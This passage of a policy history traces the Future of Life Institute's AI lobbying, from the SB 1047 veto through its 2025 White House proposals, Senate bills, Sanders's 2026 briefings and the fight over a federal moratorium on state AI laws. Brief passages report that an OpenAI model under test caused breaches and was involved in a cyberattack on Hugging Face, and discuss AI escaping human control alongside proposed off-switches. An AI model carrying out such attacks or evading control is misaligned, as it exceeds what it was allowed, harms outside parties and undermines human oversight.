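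The first two complaints suggest opposite remedies, since the state should cover more models if small ones are also dangerous, but fewer if the rules burden harmless uses. A law on the largest models would at least be a start on the first problem. The second complaint also overstated what the bill did. A company that used a covered model to sort customer emails would have had no duties beyond those that came with the model itself, which concerned only catastrophic harm. Newsom's complaint about the evidence was stronger, because the science of testing models for dangerous abilities was immature, as FLI itself had told Congress.

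Newsom said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and took this as a reason to regulate with care. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) cited the same number to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in overseeing massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

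Bailey (2024) was more hopeful in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*. He saw the debate as an encouraging sign that policymakers were starting to pay attention to AI, and thought the veto could make way for more practical rules based on research and consensus.

Aguirre (2024) responded for FLI the next day in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, calling the decision "incredibly disappointing" and saying the bill had only held the largest companies to voluntary commitments they had already made. But the bill went beyond what those companies had promised the White House in 2023, which was to test their models before release, with some outside help, and to protect the models' weights. It would also have required them to hire auditors every year and build in a way to shut their models down, and it would have subjected them to fines.

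Aguirre also said that the lobbying could "only be reasonably interpreted in one way", as a sign that the companies wanted to be accountable to no one. This was unfair to some critics. Lofgren wanted action on other AI harms, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told the Assembly in June that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. His interpretation also doesn't fit Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated and which ended up mildly in favor. The Future of Life Institute's *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* said that this was only the beginning and that the campaign had prepared the way for similar efforts.

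### Who turned out to be right?

Newsom's concern about smaller models soon looked more justified. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The compute was about a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold, and the cost was about an eighteenth of its dollar threshold. A law that relied on these thresholds would have missed some very strong models within months, though a capable model is not necessarily dangerous.

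The supporters were right that larger models were coming. Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and most outside estimates put its training at more than 10²⁶ operations. Their warnings about danger also held up fairly well. Anthropic had told California that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. This was a company's judgment about its own product, not an actual attack, but SB 1047 would have required that kind of assessment.

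The breaches that an OpenAI model caused during testing in 2026 match SB 1047's terms less closely. The damage was far below $500 million. The bill would have let OpenAI keep testing only if it had a safety protocol and reasonable security in place. It might also have required OpenAI to report the breaches within 72 hours of learning of them.

Those who wanted to leave the problem to the federal government have achieved the least. The bills to make the AI Safety Institute permanent died in January 2025, and that same month President Trump revoked the executive order that the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had cited as the better alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

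SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test other predictions, such as that it would have driven startups out of California or stopped Meta from releasing its models. Aguirre's claim that the veto "massively" increased the likelihood of an AI disaster is equally hard to check, and he gave no estimate of how much difference the bill would have made.

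## 2025: proposals to a new Congress and administration

Republicans controlled both chambers of the new Congress in January 2025. Donald Trump returned to the White House that month on a platform that included repealing Biden's executive order on AI. FLI had spent two years asking a Democratic Senate for licensing, liability rules and a new agency. The new leadership was unlikely to want any of these, and FLI soon stopped making them its main proposals.

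### A primer for newcomers

FLI began with a short primer that made no requests. The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated January 13, gives new members and their staff a glossary, a summary of existing proposals and a list of seven risks: cyberattacks; loss of control over a superintelligent system; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; deepfakes; concentration of power; bias; and job loss. FLI wrote the list for both parties. Its entry on bias mentions "politically or demographically biased outputs", which covers both the Republican complaint that chatbots lean left and the Democratic one about discrimination.

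FLI cited one experiment in the list, writing that researchers had used an AI system to identify 40,000 chemical weapon compounds. In that experiment, published in 2022, scientists at a small American drug company took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, but the scientists made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work as weapons. The software was narrow AI, which FLI wanted to leave to existing regulators.

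FLI counted more than 120 AI bills in the previous year and summarized a handful of proposals. The closest to FLI's own proposals was a framework by Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues, which included risk-based licenses for frontier models. Romney had left the Senate ten days before the guide came out. Another was the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, whose lead sponsor was John Thune, the new Senate majority leader. The bill relied on companies to certify their own compliance. FLI described it without criticism, though it had told California legislators that big companies should not grade their own homework.

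FLI's preferences show in its descriptions of the deepfake bills and the 2024 Senate roadmap. It noted that the bills did not make developers liable. It also wrote that the roadmap had emphasized the need to hold developers accountable for harm to consumers, although the senators had only asked committees to consider whether new standards were needed.

The guide covers the federal standards agency NIST, the AI Safety Institute inside it, and the Defense Department, which was to run classified tests of advanced models. It also summarizes Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked a week after the guide was published.

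FLI's *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy* (Tsalidis, 2025), from March, lists the leaders, jurisdiction and recent AI bills of each relevant congressional committee. The entry for the Senate Commerce Committee, by then led by Ted Cruz of Texas, notes that the committee had approved bills to put the AI Safety Institute into law. FLI was still updating the guide in May 2026. Such guides cost little to produce and probably don't count as lobbying. They also make staffers aware of FLI before there is a bill to argue about.

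### Thune's former aide writes to the White House

Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Brakel said in an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, that more than 8,000 people and organizations sent comments. FLI submitted its comments, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), on March 14.

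Van Beek had just spent 20 years working for Thune and had advised him on intelligence and nuclear weapons. His title at FLI, chief government affairs officer, suggests that FLI hired him to manage relations with Congress and the administration, though FLI does not seem to have published a fuller description of the job. Federal law bars highly paid Senate aides from lobbying the Senate for a year after they leave. The ban probably applied to someone of Van Beek's rank, in which case he could write to the White House in March 2025 but could not yet lobby his former Senate colleagues.

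He introduced FLI as an organization whose first research grants came from Elon Musk, who was still one of its advisers. Musk was then in the White House, running Trump's effort to shrink the government. The submission does not contain the word "extinction".

### Protecting the presidency

FLI grouped its first four requests under the aim of protecting the presidency from losing power to "an out-of-control AI or rival authority".

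FLI asked the administration to halt the development of AI that could escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. FLI called this a moratorium, but it was separate from the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated that summer. FLI also wanted the government to monitor work toward superintelligence, possibly through an office in the National Security Council, and to prepare for emergencies. Every advanced system would need an off-switch that stopped it automatically when it behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart the system. The most capable systems would also have a dead-man's switch, which normally stops a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may run.

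Fourth, FLI asked for tougher antitrust enforcement against the largest technology companies. It cited a Federal Trade Commission study which found that five of them had not reported 94 acquisitions above the usual size threshold, though exemptions may have covered some of these. FLI noted that the study began under Joe Simons, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, presumably to show that antitrust enforcement was not just a Biden policy.

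This was an odd way to argue for AI safety, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous to everyone, and its effect on the powers of one office is a minor part of the problem. The argument suited its reader, but it led FLI to leave out the danger of a president using AI to gather power, which it might otherwise have raised. In January FLI had warned about AI leaving power "in the hands of a few elites", but by March the only threats it named were companies, rival authorities and AI itself. Like Tegmark's 2023 plan, the proposed halt also lacked a test for deciding in advance which systems could escape control.

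### Ideology, religion and jobs

Executive Order 14179 called for AI free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". FLI used this language to argue for a ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion. Under the proposal, the Federal Trade Commission would investigate suspect systems, and Congress would authorize it to impose penalties. FLI cited a paper on biases in the values of AI models and Sam Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. Neither is evidence that such a system existed in 2025. FLI did not explain how to measure persuasion, and a ban on persuasive speech would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

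FLI also proposed a council of religious representatives under the White House Faith Office and the White House science office. It argued that about three quarters of Americans identify with a traditional faith but that religious views were largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. It included another quote from Altman, who had called AI a "magic intelligence in the sky".

FLI wanted the Secretary of Labor to plan how to track and soften the effects of AI on employment. It gave details only for the tracking, asking for regular figures for each state and reports on the industries most at risk.

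### Keeping the technology at home

The longest technical passage proposed export controls on a small group of frontier models, for which FLI coined the name RESTRICT. NIST would choose the models based on the views of the intelligence agencies and how much each model could help with catastrophic cyberattacks or terrorism, including biological weapons. Open models would not be exempt. FLI said this would end the "free giveaway" of American technology and cited a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a military model on Meta's Llama.

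The chips running these models would need a license that an authorized server renewed regularly. A chip would stop working if the renewal did not arrive or if it detected that it was outside an approved area. This would make stolen or smuggled chips much less useful. It would also let whoever controlled the servers switch off a private data center. That is a considerable power to give the executive branch, and FLI proposed no limits on it.

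FLI asked that AI companies get privileged access to the power grid only if they could show they were secure against foreign theft. It called for a whistleblower program to take reports of loss of control, negligence and ideological bias. It also wanted NIST to define which security incidents companies must report, with a 72-hour deadline for critical ones.

The White House could have acted on some of these proposals immediately. A president can add staff to the National Security Council, convene a religious council or order a labor study. The administration could also have imposed export controls on models, because Congress had already given the Commerce Department broad powers over exports. But no existing law clearly lets a president forbid a company to develop a type of AI, and NIST, a standards body, cannot require anyone to report anything. FLI acknowledged that its proposals on whistleblowers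 and persuasion penalties needed Congress, but did not say the same about banning a type of AI or requiring reports.

### What changed from 2024

| Subject | To the Senate, 2024 | To the White House, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of advanced systems | Independent audit and license | No request |
| Liability | Strict for the largest models, presumed negligence for the next tier | No request |
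| Central AI authority | Yes | No, but possibly a monitoring office in the National Security Council |
| Development of uncontrollable AI | No separate ban among the main proposals | Halt |
| Which models count | Example numbers for compute, parameters and data | NIST to draw red lines; compute threshold for chips left open |
| Chips | Location reporting and emergency shutdown | The same, with a license that lapses unless renewed |
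| Open models | Count as exports | Count as exports |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | Program that also covers ideological bias |
| Deepfakes | Labels, tracing and liability | Brief mention of synthetic media |
| Antitrust, religion, jobs, power grid | Not among the main proposals | Yes |

Most of the measures that remained had a national security argument behind them. The two that disappeared were licensing, which would have let auditors block a product, and liability, which would have let injured people collect damages. Without them, FLI's program depended much more on the goodwill of the president in office.

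In one respect the 2025 version was stricter, because the halt would have applied to development and not just to distribution.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had probably changed how it presented its proposals more than it had changed its views. On its US policy page, FLI features the submission as its main paper but also asks for AI to meet the safety guarantees people expect of medicines and aircraft, both of which need federal approval before sale in the United States.

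### What the administration did with it

Companies, by contrast, wanted a clearer federal framework but argued strongly against rules that might hamper innovation, The Hill reported. OpenAI asked for the "freedom to innovate". In his April talk, Brakel criticized the large AI companies' lobbying in Washington and recommended that their lobbying match their public statements about safety.

The White House published the plan on July 23. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the plan's section on federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. Other parts resembled FLI's requests, directing agencies to explore ways of verifying where advanced chips are, study AI's effects on employment and prepare for AI incidents. But the plan did not include a halt, mandatory off-switches or a ban on persuasive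 systems, and it encouraged open models, which FLI wanted to restrict. It also discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

The resemblances are weak evidence that FLI influenced the plan. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill on chip location in May, and almost any sensible idea would have appeared in several of the 8,000 submissions.

### Three Senate bills

In the fall of 2025, senators of both parties revived licensing and liability proposals in new bills. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had led the 2023 hearings with Richard Blumenthal, helped introduce all three of the main bills.

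Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to give the department any information it requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

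This bill comes closest of the three to FLI's 2024 license, but developers would only have to take part in the tests before release, not pass them. A system that did badly could still be released while Congress reviewed the results. The bill's threshold is also ten times the one FLI had suggested.

The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products. An injured person could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. The bill generally requires the victim to prove the defect, so FLI's 2024 plan would have done more for the victims of large models. But the bill applies to AI of any size, so a family could sue the maker of a small chatbot.

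Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for anyone under 18 and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. Chatbots would have to remind users regularly that they are not human. A company that knowingly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000.

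It is unclear whether FLI formally endorsed any of these bills, though the first two fit its earlier requests well. FLI's newsletter from the end of October 2025, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, praises two new California laws but does not mention the Senate bills. Its main item was FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but did not name a bill that would create one. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama; and seven former members of Congress.

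None of the three bills had become law by August 3, 2026, when the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated its tracker of selected federal AI bills. The only bill it listed as enacted was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a request. It places no duties on the developers of AI that makes such images, so FLI's January complaint about deepfake bills applies to it too. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

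### Tegmark and the senators in 2026

FLI's most visible contact with the Senate in 2026 was through Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, who hosted a public panel at the Capitol on April 29 with Tegmark and three other researchers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, scientists could meet with each other.

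All four panelists thought prominent warnings about AI were not overstated, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Tegmark put the chance higher. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, though Schumer had devoted a closed forum to it in December 2023.

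Two events over the summer gave Sanders a larger audience. In July, an OpenAI model under test was involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that neither company took the dangers seriously. Sanders cited the post when he invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16 (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). The speakers he announced were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

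Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece, reported that Hinton attended the closed briefing and warned as he left that there was perhaps a year left to set limits. Tegmark told Fox News Digital afterward that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). FLI had left that licensing idea out of its submission to Trump. It is unclear which senators came or what they asked.

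Other senators, Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, were already negotiating a narrower bipartisan safety bill, which sources considered the only realistic chance of passing one before the November elections, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on the draft, but did not name FLI. Any ban on Van Beek's lobbying the Senate would have expired by then, and his former boss was one of the three negotiators, but no public evidence shows that he took part. FLI was far from the only group pushing for legislation, as OpenAI was also asking Congress that month for mandatory national safety requirements.

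On September 23, a week after the briefing, Sanders unveiled his own bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill went further than FLI's 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting a prohibition.

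## May to July 2025: the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

While the White House was still working on its AI Action Plan, House Republicans moved to stop the states from regulating AI. On May 11, 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of the budget reconciliation bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill (Hendrix, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025). Section 43201(c) would have barred every state, county and city from enforcing its own AI laws for ten years. Since SB 1047, FLI had treated such laws as a way to make progress while Congress stalled.

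The idea dated to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested overriding state laws alongside a strong federal standard. Van Beek told Obsolete that the real momentum came when the administration asked for comments on the Action Plan and many companies requested preemption.

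Few of those companies had asked for this much. Google wanted a national framework in place of the state laws, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. TechNet, a trade group, suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed. Section 43201(c) covered all AI and set no national standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". He nevertheless became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House.

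### What the section barred

The committee's text would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. Legislatures could still have passed such laws, but the ban on enforcement would have covered them as well as laws already in force.

The committee exempted laws from the moratorium if their main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI or to speed up permits and paperwork for it. A state could impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability, only if federal law required them or if a general law imposed them in the same way on other systems "that provide comparable functions". Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

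The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them, and a state's negligence law would have failed because its purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Supporters of the moratorium read the text less strictly. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future (2025), for example, wrote to Senate leaders on May 28 that states could still enforce technology-neutral laws on consumer protection, civil rights and public safety.

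The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, took the opposite view in *Ten Years of Total Immunity*. It argued that AI usually replaces a person, not another machine, so there would be no comparable system and the exception for general laws would not preserve any of them. In one example, a self-driving car could go 90 miles an hour through a school zone without breaking any enforceable law. A judge would probably have enforced the speed limit anyway by finding that it regulates driving, not AI. The group had better grounds for its worry about lawsuits, because the text listed civil liability among the requirements it restricted. A mother in Florida was then suing the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company could have argued that the moratorium blocked her claim.

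House leaders changed the text before the final vote. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and it exempted state laws that carried criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Public Citizen's *Stop AI Preemption* attributes the exemption to a backlash against the original version. Under the revised text, a state could have prosecuted someone for using AI to make sexual images of a child, but a law that only let victims sue might still have been blocked.

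Estimates of how many laws the moratorium would affect varied widely. Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016, 20 of them in California, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the moratorium, put the number at nearly 100. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed it, found at least 200, including rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Much of the gap comes from what each group considered an AI law. The bill's definitions were so loose that a court could have applied the moratorium to more laws than any of them counted.

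### One vote in the House

Guthrie's committee approved the moratorium early on May 14, after an amendment to remove it failed. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She wrote that she would have voted no, and that she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. If she had voted no on May 22, the bill would have failed 214 to 215, unless House leaders had found another vote. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, most of the organized opposition formed only after the House had voted.

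### The Senate ties it to broadband

The House text had a procedural problem in the Senate because a ban on state laws does not by itself spend or raise money. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

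Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handled the section, therefore tied the moratorium to spending. His June 5 text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that helps states extend internet service, and made the moratorium a condition of receiving the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, compared the two texts and pointed out that Cruz had also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws.

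It was unclear which money a state would lose. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text let the Commerce Department withdraw BEAD grants it had already promised and reissue them with the moratorium attached. She calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz was using new money worth 1.2 percent of the program to control all of it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely agree with her.

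Arnold and Bullock also found that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. An AI company sued by a state could have raised the moratorium as a defense, or gone to federal court first to stop the state, without the Commerce Department's approval. They argued that private enforcement violated the Byrd Rule, because a state's promise to the government can be a condition of a grant but a third party's right to sue cannot.

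On Saturday, June 21, the parliamentarian nevertheless let the provision stay. Cruz's staff had by then renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). Van Beek told Obsolete that he was shocked by the ruling and had "never seen that before" in two decades as a Senate aide. He had expected the Byrd Rule to kill the moratorium because it was so plainly a policy proposal, and had not expected to be fighting over it so early.

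The parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26. Cruz then revised the text so that a state would risk its existing broadband money only if it accepted some of the new money. Cantwell still disputed this four days later, but on Cruz's reading, states could now refuse the moratorium by declining the new money. Refusing would have been easier for rich states. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. This was a serious defect in a measure meant to end the patchwork of state rules, because the states most likely to accept were the rural, mostly Republican ones that regulated AI least, while California could have turned the money down and kept its laws.

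The moratorium went through four main versions:

| | House, May 22 | Senate, June 5 | Senate, late June | Blackburn-Cruz deal, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Whom it bound | Every state | States taking federal broadband money | States taking any of the new $500 million | States taking any of the new $500 million |
| Criminal laws | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Laws on child sexual abuse material exempt if they passed a burden test |

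### The case for a moratorium

Congress has the power to regulate commerce among the states, and few products cross state lines as easily as a chatbot. Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds, the two Republicans among the four hosts of the 2023 AI forums, defended the idea of a moratorium, according to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025). Young cited the commerce power, and Rounds called the concept important. A California rule also affects Texans, who cannot vote for California's legislators, so those legislators have little reason to consider the burden on them.

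Supporters also worried about the number of state AI bills. The Alliance for the Future counted more than a thousand pending in the states. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that state legislation used 57 definitions of AI, so a company would need legal advice to find out which laws applied to it. Alvarez (2025) criticized the moratorium in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, but conceded that small companies' concerns about cost might have a basis.

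Supporters of the moratorium also cited competition with China. Cruz's committee titled its fact sheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that companies needed to build technology for the military without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". If the American lead is a matter of months, delays from state rules could erase much of it. State legislators do not run the country's defense or see its intelligence on Chinese AI, so they are poorly placed to judge that risk.

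Supporters' last argument was that a pause would give Congress time to write one national standard before the states adopted fifty different ones. Once a dozen large states have their own rules and agencies to enforce them, their delegations in Congress will defend those rules, and a single standard becomes harder to pass. Sam Altman added that, because AI was moving so fast, a detailed rule that took several years to write could be out of date by the time it was finished. The states would have kept their general laws during the pause. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists laws on deceptive business practices, civil rights, product recalls and ordinary negligence among those the Senate text exempted. If that reading was right, people harmed by AI would have lost much less protection than critics claimed.

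### The case against

Critics mainly objected that Congress would override the states' rules without replacing them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sympathized with companies that wanted simpler rules, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times op-ed. He wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

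The moratorium would also have made a federal standard less likely. Companies that dislike state laws have a reason to accept a national standard in their place, but with the state laws already suspended, they could have waited out the decade. Recent history supports this suspicion. Alvarez writes that companies complaining about a patchwork of privacy laws were often the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have replaced it. The text had no provision to end the pause early if Congress failed to act, though a two-year deadline would have answered much of this objection.

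Obsolete described preemption without a federal replacement as something Congress had never really done. That slightly overstates the case, given the internet tax ban of 1998 and a 1978 law that barred states from regulating airline fares while winding down federal control of them. Alvarez draws a better distinction between the internet tax ban, which covered one well-defined activity, and the AI moratorium, which would have reached hiring, health care, housing and elections. Ten years is also a long time in AI. A ban passed in 2015 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

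Critics doubted that the state laws conflicted much. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters to name two AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Chilson offered the 57 definitions, which are inconsistent but not contradictory. Companies usually handle such differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. That still costs money, and it gives the strictest state the most influence, so it does not answer the objection that California would be setting rules for Texans, who cannot vote there. As for China, its government already regulated AI more tightly than Washington did, and its companies had kept gaining on American ones.

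The federalism argument was most persuasive to Republicans. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the bill and Trump's goals for AI, but could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Alvarez also questions whether the moratorium was constitutional, because it made no exception for how states run their own elections and courts. One Texas court, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to invent evidence or citations.

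Many of the laws at risk protected children and consumers, and a good number came from Republican states. Utah had extended its law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected musicians from imitations of their voices. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would apply to laws against deceptive deepfakes, automated scam calls and software that helps landlords set rents. In Texas, where the legislature meets every two years, state senator Angela Paxton realized that Congress was about to undo a child-safety law she and her colleagues had just passed, and that they could not respond until 2027.

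### Who fought it

The opposition was large and had little else in common. It included the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Brennan Center both objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a press release from Cantwell's side. The main joint efforts were these:

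| Date in 2025 | Who | What they did | FLI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40 state attorneys general | Letter to Congress | None; officials only |
| May 19 | Demand Progress and more than 140 other groups | Letter to the House | Not a signatory |
| May 21 | 77 groups led by Common Sense Media, Encode and others | Letter to congressional leaders | Unclear |
| June 3 | 260 state legislators from all 50 states | Letter to both chambers | None; officials only |
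| By June 17 | Common Sense Media, ARI, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others | More than 60,000 signatures | Not among the named organizers |
| Late June | 17 Republican governors | Letter to congressional leaders | None; officials only |
| June 30 | More than 130 groups | Letter to the Senate | Signatory |

FLI did not sign the first of the group letters, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), although ARI and Encode both did. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, was FLI's partner in the 2023 licensing proposal. Most of the signatories were labor, civil rights, consumer and progressive groups. It is not publicly known whether FLI declined to sign or was not asked.

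Creative industry groups were involved from the start. Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians and the Costume Designers Guild signed in May, and the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists joined the June 30 letter. These groups mattered out of proportion to their number because the constituents of Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose vote became widely sought, include Nashville's music industry.

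ARI probably did more than any other AI policy group to oppose the moratorium. It analyzed the drafts and was one of four lead signatories of the June 30 letter. It also gathered 25,000 petitions in two weeks with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen (MacKenzie, *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, 2025). Demand Progress (2025) reported that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. The two totals may overlap, and advocates often count a form email the same as a phone call.

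### FLI's campaign

FLI lobbied against the moratorium, according to Obsolete, but most of the publicly visible part of its campaign took place in the media. FLI's newsletter after the vote, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), lists a video advertisement about the dangers of preemption, which FLI released before the Senate removed the provision, and a talk in Singapore in which Brakel analyzed the largest companies' lobbying on the issue.

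Van Beek became FLI's main spokesman on the bill. The one-year ban on lobbying former Senate colleagues probably still applied to him, but he could still talk to reporters. He told the Washington Post and others that if preemption became law, "a nail salon in D.C. would have more rules to follow" than AI companies. The comparison was fair for rules written for a particular trade, since the District of Columbia licenses manicurists and nobody licenses AI developers. It was unfair in that AI companies would still have had to obey federal law and, on the supporters' reading, ordinary state law. In an interview with the Washington Reporter, Van Beek accused supporters of wanting to "let the companies run wild" without preparing for foreseeable problems.

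FLI signed the June 30 letter led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI. The other signatories included Greenpeace, the Institute for Family Studies, dozens of groups against child exploitation and a public library in Reading, Pennsylvania. The letter attacked the compromise that Blackburn had just reached with Cruz, almost entirely on behalf of children, artists and consumers, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. FLI later thanked the coalition in its newsletter but did not disclose there that FLI had signed the letter.

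In his best-known statement, made after the vote, Tegmark called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab" and told Time that the heads of AI companies admitted they could not control their systems "and yet they demand immunity from any meaningful oversight". Amodei, who runs one of those companies, had publicly opposed the moratorium in June, before the vote.

### The last 48 hours

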